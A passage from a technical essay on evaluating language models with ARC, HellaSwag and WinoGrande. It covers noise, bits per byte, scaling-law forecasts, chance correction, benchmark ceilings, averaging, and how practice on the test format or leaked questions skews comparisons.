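On ARC the ratio rises almost sevenfold, and small models rank 285 of the 300 pairs correctly, up from 250. On HellaSwag the ratio rises modestly, but the number of correctly ranked pairs increases by more than on ARC. On WinoGrande the ratio falls, yet decision accuracy rises from chance level to three quarters of the pairs.

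The last two columns measure success at different prediction tasks, though. The formula for decision accuracy applies the same score to both the small and the large models, so the target appears to change along with the predictor. The 95.0% for ARC means that small models' bits per byte predict large models' bits per byte, but they may not predict which large model will answer more questions correctly.

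This probably explains WinoGrande's 75.0%. Since the software scores only the words after the blank, bits per byte on the correct version mostly reflects how well a model predicts ordinary English. The same recipe can be best for that in both small and large models, even if none of them can determine whether the garage or the backyard is small. The 75.0% is therefore good evidence for the ranking as a measure of text prediction, but weak evidence for it as a measure of common sense.

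Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ran a test with a fixed target in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They ranked the same 25 recipes by the task accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models, then tried to predict that ranking from models of 4 to 90 million parameters. Their scores measure how closely a small model's predictions follow a written expert solution, for example how often the expert's next token is among the model's top few guesses. The best of these scores matched direct testing of small models with about 10,000 times less compute. Scores based on probabilities can therefore predict accuracy, but these scores differ from bits per byte, so the result may not hold for bits per byte on WinoGrande.

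There is also some reason to doubt how much steadier probability-based scores are than accuracy. Madaan and colleagues report a much higher signal-to-noise ratio for a probability-based score than for accuracy on both ARC and HellaSwag. But they define signal as the average score, and their models' average probability score on ARC was 0.268, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing. If only the part above chance counts as signal, the ratio on ARC is about 17 for accuracy and 26 for the probability-based score, while on HellaSwag it is about 390 for accuracy and 230 for the probability-based score. Heineman and colleagues avoid this problem by using the spread between models as the signal.

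Bits per byte is safest for comparing models with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) tests models that have learned nothing and treat every token as equally likely. Their accuracy on MMLU was 22.95% with every tokenizer, but their bits per byte ranged from 4.34 to 10.00. The differences are smaller for trained models, but the paper still finds only a weak link between bits per byte and task scores when their tokenizers differ. In *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026), models that read single bytes had better bits per byte than a model that read tokens, but did worse on benchmarks. This problem affects a comparison of Llama with Qwen, which use different tokenizers, but not a comparison of data recipes that keeps the tokenizer fixed, as most do.

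### Forecasting a larger model's score

Developers also use small models to forecast the actual score of a large one. Heineman and colleagues did this in two steps. The first predicts *L*, the model's loss on the right answers (the same quantity that underlies bits per byte), from its parameters *N* and training tokens *D*:

*L* = *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β + *E*.

The two fractions shrink as the model and its training text grow, and *E* is the loss that would remain no matter how large both became. The second step converts the loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, which is flat near chance and near the top, and steep in between. Both steps were fitted to models of up to 3.2 billion parameters and then used to forecast the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model.

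| Benchmark | Error in accuracy, relative | Error in accuracy, points | Error in bits per byte, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.4% | 0.3 | 1.2% |
| WinoGrande | 12.5% | 10.0 | 0.8% |
| ARC | 13.0% | 8.4 | 3.2% |

The HellaSwag forecast is about as good as it could be, since the 13B model's own score moves by 0.3% between checkpoints. The errors on WinoGrande and ARC are around ten times the checkpoint noise, so noise in the large model is not the main cause. The last column shows that the first step, forecasting loss, works on all three tests. The problem is in the second step, from loss to accuracy. This is clearest on WinoGrande, where the forecast of bits per byte is nearly perfect but the accuracy forecast is off by 10 points.

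These are errors for a single target model, and they depend on the fit. When Heineman and colleagues used only models of up to 1 billion parameters, the error rose to 1.4% on HellaSwag but fell to 10.3% on WinoGrande and 9.7% on ARC. HellaSwag's error is much lower than the other two in both fits, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

### Tests for the first weeks of training

The signal is weakest at the start of training, when developers most want to know whether a design is working. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026) describes a competition to find science tests that are informative at this stage. The organizers supplied checkpoints from throughout training for models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, in two designs per size. Half of an entry's mark depended on how smoothly scores rose, and 10% on whether the ranking of the two designs stayed the same. The other 40% depended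 on whether a model trained on scientific text scored higher than one trained only on web pages.

HellaSwag did very well on the first two criteria and scored zero on the third. Its curves were smooth even for the smallest models, but the scientific and web-only models got similar results on it. A benchmark can therefore have little noise and still miss the change a team is making. ARC Easy did well on all three criteria, and the organizers used it as a second baseline alongside MMLU in cloze format.

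The teams had mixed results with probabilities. Two scored the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong answers, one using the average of the wrong answers and the other using the most probable wrong answer. Both reported smoother or more informative curves after also removing questions on which the models had learned little. A third team used only the probability of the right answer, normalized for length, which is close to bits per byte. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, its mark was 0.63 with this score, down from 0.75 with accuracy. The wrong answers seem to carry useful information about science that bits per byte leaves out. However, because the first two teams also removed questions, it is hard to say how much of their success came from the score itself.

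### Choosing a test by model size

The smallest detectable gap is similar for each kind of luck. The table gives 95% margins in points. The last column converts the 13B model's checkpoint noise into points, using its scores of about 65% on ARC, 84% on HellaSwag and 80% on WinoGrande. This assumes that the noise and the scores were measured with the same answer format.

| Benchmark | Different questions, answers paired | Different seed, 7B | Different checkpoint, 13B |
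|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| HellaSwag | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| WinoGrande | 2.4 | not measured | 2.0 |

A gap in a single comparison should therefore be at least about 3 points on ARC, 1 on HellaSwag or 2.5 on WinoGrande before anyone acts on it. Averaging the last several checkpoints or training each recipe twice lowers the part of this threshold that comes from training variation.

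Which test to prefer depends on size and on what differs between the models:

| Comparison | Use first | Add | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipes, up to about 1B parameters | ARC Easy accuracy in cloze format | Bits per byte on ARC and HellaSwag, if the tokenizer is the same | WinoGrande accuracy |
| Released models, 1B to 2B | HellaSwag, all 10,042 questions | WinoGrande | Bits per byte across different tokenizers |
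| Released models, 7B to 13B | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | ARC gaps under 3 points |
| Released models, about 30B and above | A harder test | HellaSwag and WinoGrande | A ranking based on any one of the three |

The recommendation for small models assumes that the goal is to measure general quality. If a recipe adds scientific text, HellaSwag may miss the benefit, and ARC Easy is the better guide. For models of about 30 billion parameters, Heineman and colleagues' figures support two alternatives to HellaSwag, MMLU Pro and TriviaQA (trivia questions without answer options). At 32B, their ratios are 15.0 and 27.2, compared with 8.2 for HellaSwag.

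## Putting gaps from different benchmarks on one scale

A ten-point lead on WinoGrande covers more of the available range than a ten-point lead on ARC. Guessing earns 50% on WinoGrande and 25% on ARC, so ten points are a fifth of the range between guessing and a perfect score on WinoGrande, but less than a seventh on ARC. Accuracy also rises faster in the middle of that range than at either end.

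### The S-shaped curve

The two-step forecasts in the previous section first predict a model's loss on the right answers, *L*, from its parameters *N* and training tokens *D*, and then turn the loss into accuracy. For the second step, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used this formula:

accuracy = *b* + *a* ÷ (1 + e^(*k*(*L* − *L*₀)))

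*b* is the floor, the score of a model that guesses, and *b* + *a* is the ceiling. A model with loss *L*₀ scores halfway between them, and *k* sets how steep the curve is there, with the signs arranged so that *k* is positive. All the constants come from fitting the formula to small models.

The curve is flat at first because a weak model ranks the right answers so low that a modest improvement rarely moves one into first place. It is steeper in the middle, where many right answers rank just below first, and flattens again near the top because few wrong answers are left to correct.

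Take an invented test with four answers, a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 100%, *k* = 8 and *L*₀ = 1.0 bits per byte:

| Loss (bits per byte) | Accuracy | Gain from the last 0.2 of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 25.6% | – |
| 1.4 | 27.9% | 2.3 |
| 1.2 | 37.6% | 9.7 |
| 1.0 | 62.5% | 24.9 |
| 0.8 | 87.4% | 24.9 |
| 0.6 | 97.1% | 9.7 |
| 0.4 | 99.4% | 2.3 |

The same improvement in loss can raise accuracy by 2 points or by 25, depending on the model's starting loss. On a test with two answer choices and the same *k* and *L*₀, every gain would be a third smaller, and the largest would be 16.6 points.

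The first step, *L* = *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β + *E*, also has diminishing returns. If α is 0.3, multiplying the parameters by ten halves *A* ÷ *N*^α. If that term is 0.4 for a model of 100 million parameters and the other two terms add up to 0.8, the loss is 1.2 at 100 million parameters, 1.0 at 1 billion and 0.9 at 10 billion. On the invented test, the first tenfold increase adds 24.9 points. The second adds only 14.2 because the loss fell half as far, even though the curve is still steep.

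Bhagia and colleagues fitted both steps to 16 models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. On each benchmark, the points from models of all sizes fell close to one shared curve. They then forecast the scores of two much larger models, OLMo 2 7B and 13B, and came within two points on HellaSwag for both. On ARC, their forecasts were about 17% below the actual scores. They left WinoGrande out of the main results because its scores were noisier. In a side analysis of the 7B model, the second step alone missed the WinoGrande score by 23.7%, but the full forecast missed by 8.9%. The errors in the two steps must therefore have partly cancelled.

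### Correcting for guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *s* of the questions and guesses on the rest. If guessing succeeds with probability *c*, its accuracy is *p* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*. Solving for *s* gives the chance-corrected score:

*s* = (*p* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*).

Guessing now scores 0 and a perfect paper scores 1. A corrected gap is the raw gap divided by 1 − *c*, which is 0.75 on ARC and HellaSwag and 0.50 on WinoGrande. Here is the correction for the two models at the ends of Gu and colleagues' list, with cloze scores throughout:

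| Benchmark | Pythia-1B | Llama3-70B | Raw gap | Corrected scores | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 31.4% | 69.0% | 37.6 | 0.09 and 0.59 | 0.50 |
| HellaSwag | 48.0% | 89.5% | 41.5 | 0.31 and 0.86 | 0.55 |
| WinoGrande | 52.7% | 84.1% | 31.4 | 0.05 and 0.68 | 0.63 |

WinoGrande has the smallest raw gap but the largest gap after correcting for guessing. Its raw gap is small because guessing alone scores 50%, which leaves only half of the scale to separate the models. The correction does not remove the effect of the answer format, though. If both models were given lettered options, the ARC gap would be 0.93.

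The assumption that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly is crude. A model that can always rule out two of four answers gets half the questions right, which the formula converts to knowing a third of them. A weak model can also favor wrong answers and score below the nominal chance level.

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured the chance level by training ten tiny models and averaging their scores. Under the per-character cloze rule, this gave 21.5% on ARC, 29.1% on ARC Easy and 25.2% on HellaSwag. The ARC figure is below 25%, which fits the Challenge Set's many misleading wrong answers. Using the measured level instead of 25% makes little difference when the gap is wide. Under the same rule, Pythia-1B and Llama3-70B are 40.6 points apart on ARC, which is 0.54 of the range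 between chance and a perfect score if chance is 25%, and 0.52 if it is 21.5%.

### Why the order depends on the models

Nobody should conclude from one pair that WinoGrande is the most sensitive of the three tests. Krajewski and colleagues trained models of up to 17 billion parameters on one mixture of web text, code and mathematics, and fitted a single formula that goes straight from size and tokens to the corrected score:

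−ln *s* = *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β.

It has no *E*, on the assumption that a large enough model could answer every question correctly. The table applies the published constants to three model sizes, each with 20 training tokens per parameter. Corrected gaps are in brackets.

| Benchmark | 1B | 4B | 16B | Gap, 1B to 4B | Gap, 4B to 16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 29% | 41% | 56% | 12 (0.16) | 15 (0.19) |
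| HellaSwag | 50% | 70% | 84% | 20 (0.27) | 14 (0.19) |
| WinoGrande | 55% | 65% | 76% | 10 (0.19) | 11 (0.22) |

Between 1 and 4 billion parameters, HellaSwag separates the models best by a wide margin. Between 4 and 16 billion, its corrected gap matches ARC's and is smaller than WinoGrande's. The data and scoring are the same in both steps. The ranking changes because HellaSwag's curve becomes steep earlier than the others and has started to flatten by 16 billion parameters.

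These values come from a fitted formula, which was off by an average of 1.8 points across twelve benchmarks when tested on models that Krajewski and colleagues held out of the fit. The small differences in the last column could easily be error, but HellaSwag's fall from a clear first place is too large to be explained that way.

### Log-odds

The corrected score removes the effect of guessing but leaves the S-shape in place. Log-odds straighten the curve. The odds of a right answer are the share right divided by the share wrong, and after the correction for guessing their logarithm is

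log-odds = ln[(*p* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *p*)].

In the invented test above, every 0.2 reduction in loss adds exactly 1.6 (*k* times 0.2) to the log-odds, whether accuracy rises from 25.6% to 27.9% or from 62.5% to 87.4%. Log-odds therefore make gaps at different levels of the same benchmark comparable. But each benchmark has its own *k*, so a gap of 1.6 on HellaSwag may reflect a different improvement in loss from a gap of 1.6 on ARC.

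For Pythia-1B and Llama3-70B, the results are:

| Benchmark | Log-odds gap, ignoring chance | Log-odds gap, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 1.58 | 2.72 |
| HellaSwag | 2.22 | 2.63 |
| WinoGrande | 1.56 | 3.63 |

WinoGrande comes last without the correction and first with it. A table of log-odds should therefore state which kind it contains.

WinoGrande's 3.63 is also the least reliable figure in the table. Pythia-1B scored 52.7%, with a standard error of 1.4 points. If its true score were one standard error lower, at 51.3%, the log-odds gap would be 4.4, and if it were one standard error higher, the gap would be 3.2. The corrected gap would only range from 0.66 to 0.60. If the true score were two standard errors lower, it would be below chance (50%), and the log-odds gap couldn't be calculated because it would require the logarithm of a negative number. It can't be calculated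 on ARC with lettered options for the same reason, since Pythia-1B scored 24.1%, which is below chance.

Krajewski and colleagues had this problem when fitting their formulas, which also use logarithms. For the version based on compute alone, they excluded every model that scored less than five points above chance. That rule would exclude Pythia-1B's WinoGrande score. Five points above chance is also a sensible minimum for using log-odds, and the corrected score is safer for weaker models.

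### Faulty questions and the ceiling

Both scales assume that a perfect model would score 100%. Questions with a wrong official answer or two equally good ones lower the highest score that a model can honestly reach. Epoch AI, a research organization that combines 59 benchmarks, including these three, in one index of model ability, adjusts for both ends of the scale. It sets guessing to 0 and, where it knows a benchmark's error rate, the highest possible score to 1. With *m* for that highest score, the formula becomes

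*s* = (*p* − *c*) ÷ (*m* − *c*).

Epoch AI's example is FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics. The first version had errors in 43% of the problems in its three lower tiers, so a model that solved every sound problem would have scored about 57% on those tiers.

HellaSwag has no agreed error rate, so its ceiling depends on assumptions. The audit by Chizhov and colleagues found a wrong official answer in 1.1% of questions and more than one correct ending in 8.0%. The first assumption below is that an ideal model misses only the questions with a wrong official answer. The second adds that the model picks the official ending half the time when two are equally good, and that no question has both faults.

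| Assumption | Ceiling | Llama3-70B, corrected | Gap to Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 100% | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Wrong official answers only | 98.9% | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Half of the questions with several correct endings as well | 94.9% | 0.92 | 0.59 |

The gap changes little, but the distance to the maximum score shrinks from 0.14 to 0.08. Log-odds change more because they divide by that distance. With the lowest of these ceilings, HellaSwag's log-odds gap rises from 2.63 to 3.19 and becomes larger than ARC's.

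The ceiling is unlikely to be much lower than 94.9%. If a model could only guess on the 36% of questions that Edwin Chen's check would count as faulty, it would score at most 73%. Many models score far above that, so most of the faults must leave the right answer recognizable. Even 94.9% may be too low, since Qwen2.5-72B scored 97.5% with lettered options. But a model can also exceed an accurate ceiling by learning which of two acceptable endings the test's makers happened to mark as correct.

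Krajewski and colleagues tried to estimate ceilings from the scores by adding a constant to a formula for accuracy as a function of compute. This method gives a credible ceiling only when some models have scored close to it. For HellaSwag, the fit gave a ceiling of 0.912, or about 93% accuracy if that figure is on the corrected scale. Including the ceiling cut the formula's average error on larger models from 3.0 points to 0.8. For ARC, the fit gave no ceiling below 1. For WinoGrande, it gave 0.776, which they reject as unlikely because all the models in the fit were far from a perfect score.

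For WinoGrande, a count of bad questions is a better guide to the ceiling. *WinoWhat* removed 6.5% of the validation questions as invalid. A model that guessed on those and answered the rest correctly would score 96.8%. With that score as the ceiling, the scaled gap between Pythia-1B and Llama3-70B is 0.67. The scaled gap is larger on WinoGrande than on HellaSwag under every ceiling in the table.

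The ceiling matters most for models that score close to it. In NVIDIA's comparison of five large base models, ARC scores run from 95.2% to 97.4%, so the weakest model gets 4.8% of the questions wrong and the strongest 2.6%. If every question is sound, the strongest model makes 46% fewer errors than the weakest. If 2% of the questions have no defensible answer and both models miss them, genuine errors fall to 2.8% and 0.6% of the questions, and the strongest model makes 79% fewer. The 2.2-point gap is consistent with both cases. Saturation creates this ambiguity in addition to lowering signal-to-noise ratios, as described earlier. Resolving it requires a harder test or a careful reading of the remaining errors, because changing the scale cannot show which errors are genuine.

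### How predictable accuracy is

A common scale is most useful if scores move along it in a regular way, and researchers disagree about how often they do. The disagreement began with reports that some abilities appear suddenly once a model reaches a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of these jumps to the choice of metric, which can make steady improvement look sudden. For example, if a five-digit answer earns credit only when every digit is right, then as a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 60% to 80% to 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 8% to 33% to 77%. Their evidence came mainly from arithmetic and from BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, rather than from ARC, HellaSwag or WinoGrande.

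Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) were more pessimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and plotted accuracy against the models' loss on ordinary text. Only 18 tasks (39%) followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, were too noisy to show a pattern, had no trend, or followed an S-shaped curve. The 46 tasks include all ten in OLMES, among them ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

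The 39% therefore understates how many tasks behave regularly, because a clean S-curve counts as a failure. Counting it that way is reasonable, since someone who has seen only the flat start of the curve cannot tell when it will begin to rise. But a forecaster with models on the steep part can make much better predictions.

Lourie and colleagues also compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, both sets of models followed the same curve relating loss to HellaSwag score. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models had much higher HellaSwag scores than RedPajama models with the same loss. So whether one dataset appears to give higher HellaSwag scores at the same loss can depend entirely on the text used to measure the loss.

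Some of the irregularity may come from badly chosen training settings. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) saw no scaling law among models of 4 to 34 million parameters when they tried only four combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, at each scale, but an accurate law appeared when they tried 256. They measured loss on text, and they still accept that better metrics reduce irregular scaling on benchmarks without removing it.

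Krajewski and colleagues make the strongest case for predictability, and their twelve benchmarks include all three tests. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, their law is

−ln *s* = *A* ÷ *C*^α,

where *C* is the training compute. Each time compute grows by a certain factor, the left side halves, which is the same as taking the square root of the corrected score. A score of 0.25 becomes 0.50, then 0.71, then 0.84. The growth is slow at very low scores as well, so this short formula also produces an S-shape.

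They fitted it to smaller models and used it to forecast results for models with up to 6.7 times the compute. The first row below shows their errors. The other rows come from *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), in which Hu, Pan and colleagues trained a neural network to predict accuracy over the last 80% of a training run from the first 20%.

| Forecast | ARC | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
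| Krajewski and colleagues: larger models | 0.7 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Hu and colleagues: rest of a training run | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| S-curve fitted to loss, same runs | 3.2 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Always predicting the benchmark's average score, same runs | 5.3 | 6.6 | 3.5 |

*Average error in points.*

Errors in points also need a common scale, as the last row shows. The neural network's errors on ARC and WinoGrande are almost equal, but WinoGrande scores vary so little in these runs that always predicting the average is off by only 3.5 points. Compared with always predicting the average, the network reduces error by 92% on HellaSwag, 73% on ARC and 58% on WinoGrande. By this measure, WinoGrande is clearly the hardest of the three to forecast.

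Krajewski and colleagues argue that forecasting accuracy in one step is better because errors in a two-step forecast compound. Their two-step fits had about three times the average error of the direct law, which forecasts accuracy in one step. Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite, with errors above 30 points when they predicted accuracy directly. Part of the disagreement is probably due to how far each group extrapolated. Bhagia and colleagues forecast models with about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest model in their fit, compared with at most 6.7 times for Krajewski and colleagues. No one has yet shown that the direct law works when extrapolating as far as Bhagia and colleagues did.

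*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), the newest proposal, addresses the flat start of the curve. The researchers make a test easier by showing the model part of a worked solution or by letting a stronger model influence its choice of words. With enough help, small models that score zero on the original questions score above zero. The researchers fit one S-curve to model size and amount of help together, then use it to forecast how a large model will score without help. The median error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for an ordinary scaling law.

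That result comes from GSM8K (school mathematics), AIME (competition mathematics) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), not from ARC, HellaSwag or WinoGrande. The main comparisons are cases where some of the models score zero and others do not, which is where an ordinary fit has the least information. The idea might help with ARC in the multiple-choice format, where small models are stuck at 25%. But ARC comes without worked solutions, so someone would have to write them or use a stronger model as the helper.

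The studies support forecasting under fairly narrow conditions. The training data and scoring rule should stay the same, the small models should already score several points above chance, and the target model should not be too far from them in scale. Two released models from different companies usually meet only the scoring condition, and only if both are carefully scored the same way. A formula fitted to one model family is therefore a poor guide to the gap to expect in the other.

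### Averaging several benchmarks

Results tables often end with an average of all the accuracies. In a plain average, the benchmark on which the models differ most has the most influence on the result. For Pythia-1B and Llama3-70B, the average cloze gap is 36.8 points, and the three tests contribute to it unequally:

| Benchmark | Share of the gap, plain average | Share of the gap, corrected average |
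|---|---|---|
| ARC | 34% | 30% |
| HellaSwag | 38% | 33% |
| WinoGrande | 28% | 37% |

Averaging corrected scores gives each WinoGrande point one and a half times the weight of a point on ARC or HellaSwag, which can reverse a close result. Suppose model A scores 50% on ARC, 80% on HellaSwag and 70% on WinoGrande, and model B scores 47%, 78% and 74%. A leads on the plain average, 66.7 to 66.3, but B leads on the corrected average, 0.493 to 0.489.

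Such reversals are uncommon when models differ widely. Gu and colleagues' 15 models are in the same order under both averages of their cloze scores. The correction is worth making when the size of a lead matters or the models are nearly tied, but a lead as small as B's is within the noise on either scale.

The benchmarks still have unequal influence on the average after the correction. Among NVIDIA's five large models, scores span 2.2 points on ARC, 2.0 on HellaSwag and 5.9 on WinoGrande. WinoGrande accounts for 58% of the combined spread before the correction and 68% after it. It also has far fewer questions than HellaSwag, and dividing by 0.50 doubles its sampling error along with the gaps between models. Among strong models, differences in the corrected average therefore largely reflect differences on WinoGrande, and some of those are noise.

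One alternative is to divide each benchmark's scores by their standard deviation across the models, which gives all the benchmarks the same spread. The average then depends on which models are in the table, so adding one very weak model changes every model's average. Dividing this way also magnifies tiny differences on a saturated benchmark until they count as much as large differences on a useful one.

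Averages are better suited to tracking overall progress. Krajewski and colleagues averaged the corrected scores on ten benchmarks, including these three, and forecast the average for larger models with an error of 0.012 on the 0-to-1 scale. They excluded models that scored within five points of chance on any of the ten. Even an average this predictable can hide a gain on HellaSwag and a loss on ARC, so a comparison of two models should also list the gap on each benchmark, in points and on the corrected scale.

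## Allowing for practice on the task and leaked questions

Two equally capable models can score differently on a benchmark if one has practised the task or seen the questions. A developer may train a model on large numbers of multiple-choice questions, which is practice on the task. The benchmark's own questions may also end up in the training text, which researchers call leakage or contamination. Similarly, a pupil usually does better in an exam after working through past papers, and better still after seeing the actual paper.

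Training text can give a model practice on a task without containing leaked questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes training text matched to a set of benchmarks that includes ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The researchers deleted passages that overlapped with the test questions.

### Newer and older models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect of practice. They divided 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters into those trained before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers began to describe training choices that amount to practice. For example, Qwen 1.5's training text included instructions with answers, and the developers of StableLM 2 rewrote some of their training text to look like questions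 and answers.

They then fitted this formula to the scores:

accuracy = *r* + *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θ* × *N*.

Here *r* is the chance level, *C* is the training compute, and *c* is the point at which scores start to rise above chance. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so *θ* is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute. *θ* was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

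Next, they gave every model the same fine-tuning, which is extra training on a small, specific dataset. For MMLU, the dataset was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, so the newer models' lead disappeared.

The results for ARC and HellaSwag depended on the answer format. (The study did not include WinoGrande.)

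| Lead of newer models at equal compute | Cloze | Multiple-choice | Multiple-choice, after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | not significant | 12.0 points | not significant |
| HellaSwag | not significant | 11.4 points | not significant |

The differences marked "not significant" were all smaller than 1.5 points. So the newer models had no clear advantage in the cloze format, but led by more than 11 points on the same questions with lettered options.

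### Practice or memorized answers?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues infer that the newer models had become better at answering multiple-choice questions and had not simply memorized the answers. A model that had memorized the text of the right answers should also do better in the cloze format, which measures the probability the model assigns to that text. The newer models' lead on MMLU also vanished in the cloze format.

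This argument doesn't rule out that a model could have memorized a question together with its options and the correct letter, which might help only when the prompt shows letters. This is plausible for ARC, because many of its questions are on the web in that form. It is less plausible for HellaSwag, because its complete questions rarely turn up in searches of web text, but the newer models' lead was almost as large on that benchmark.

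A controlled experiment supports the practice explanation more directly. The researchers fine-tuned some of the older models on multiple-choice questions, and these versions scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU than the same models without fine-tuning. That gap is slightly larger than the newer models' 7-point lead over the older ones. It disappeared when both versions received the same additional fine-tuning.

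Fine-tuning might also have hurt the newer models, which could make the two groups look equal even if the newer models were better. At the usual learning rate (the size of the training steps), it lowered the scores of several newer models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, so the researchers used a lower rate for those. As a check, they chose the best of five learning rates for each newer model but not for the older ones. Even with that advantage, the newer models led by only half a point on MMLU.

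The adjustment does not always remove the whole lead. On MMLU Pro, which has ten options per question, it reduced the lead only from 3.6 to 2.4 points. The practice questions mostly had four options, and when the researchers cut MMLU Pro's questions to four options, the remaining lead was 1.6 points and no longer statistically significant. The practice material apparently has to match the test's format fairly closely. These leads are averages over many models, so an individual newer model may still be better than its compute suggests.

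### Model families and sudden jumps

Equal practice also changes how model families compare. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen 1.5 models beat Llama 2 models with similar compute on MMLU, while every Pythia model scored at about chance, so larger Pythia models appeared no better than smaller ones. After the same fine-tuning, all three families followed much the same curve of accuracy against compute. Across all 56 models, MMLU rank changed by an average of 4.8 places and a maximum of 16.

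Sudden jumps in ability have a similar explanation. With lettered options, models score near chance on ARC and HellaSwag until they reach roughly 10²² to 10²³ operations of training compute, and then improve quickly. In the cloze format, the same models show no such jump. The jump with lettered options remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues replaced accuracy with the Brier score, which gives partial credit according to the model's probabilities. All-or-nothing metrics, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo say create such jumps, therefore don't explain this one.

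Practice moved the jump in scores to smaller models and gradually smoothed it out. On MMLU, the older models began to score above chance at about 10²² training operations, the scale of Pythia-6.9B. After 64,000 practice questions, they began to do so at about 6 × 10²⁰, the scale of Pythia-410M. A straight line against the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%. The size at which a model starts to do well on ARC with lettered options therefore depends partly on how much practice its developers gave it. Differences in practice alone can give two model families very different gaps between their small and large models.

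### Training every model before the test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the adjustment to 24 benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. They compared 61 models from six families, with up to 14 billion parameters, using these steps for each benchmark:

1. Take up to 50,000 of the benchmark's training questions, and keep a separate set of up to 1,000 for validation.
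2. Fine-tune each model on the training questions for five passes, at three different learning rates. To save memory, train a small set of added parameters and leave the original ones unchanged.
3. Keep the version that scores best on the validation questions.
4. Score that version on the test questions, with no solved examples in the prompt.
5. Rank the models by score, and compare the ranking with those from the other benchmarks.

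This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. Without fine-tuning, the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between two benchmarks was 0.52, so they ranked about 76% of pairs of models in the same order. Fine-tuning raised the average correlation to 0.76, or 88% of pairs, and improved agreement for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Putting five solved examples in the prompt, a weaker form of practice, raised the average correlation only to 0.61.

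The three benchmarks in question already agreed well before the fine-tuning:

| Pair of benchmarks | Tau without fine-tuning | Tau after fine-tuning | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande and HellaSwag | 0.82 | 0.92 | 91% → 96% |
| HellaSwag and ARC | 0.79 | 0.90 | 90% → 95% |
| WinoGrande and ARC | 0.83 | 0.88 | 92% → 94% |

This is probably because the LM Evaluation Harness, which Zhang and colleagues used, scores all three in the cloze format by default, and models need little practice with that format. The correlation between ARC and Natural Questions, where a model has to write the answer, changed much more, rising from 0.43 to 0.79.

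Two benchmarks could rank every model in the same order but show gaps of different sizes, with one spreading the models over 60 points and the other over 30. The different chance levels and S-shaped curves make such differences likely.

### One common factor

Zhang and colleagues also used principal component analysis to measure how much of the variation in scores a single number per model could explain. This number, the first principal component, is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. It explained 70% of the variation without fine-tuning and 86% with it. Among the Qwen models alone, the share rose from 74% to 93%. A model's value on this component rises with its training compute.

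The 61 models run from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and nearly every skill improves over that range. Even tests of quite separate skills would therefore produce similar rankings and a large common factor, so these patterns are not enough to conclude that ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande all measure the same ability. Similarly, among children aged 5 to 15, the tallest are usually also the best at arithmetic, because height and arithmetic skill both increase with age.

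The results for models of similar size bear this out. Averaged over all pairs of the 24 benchmarks, the correlations were:

| Model size | Without fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1B to 2B | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2B to 3B | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 6B to 7B | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7B to 8B | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9B to 10B | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Even after fine-tuning, two benchmarks rank only 64% of pairs of 7-billion-parameter models in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement is also weak among 01.AI's Yi models. Those tested all have 6 or 9 billion parameters and similar training compute, and the correlation between their benchmark scores was only 0.30 after fine-tuning.

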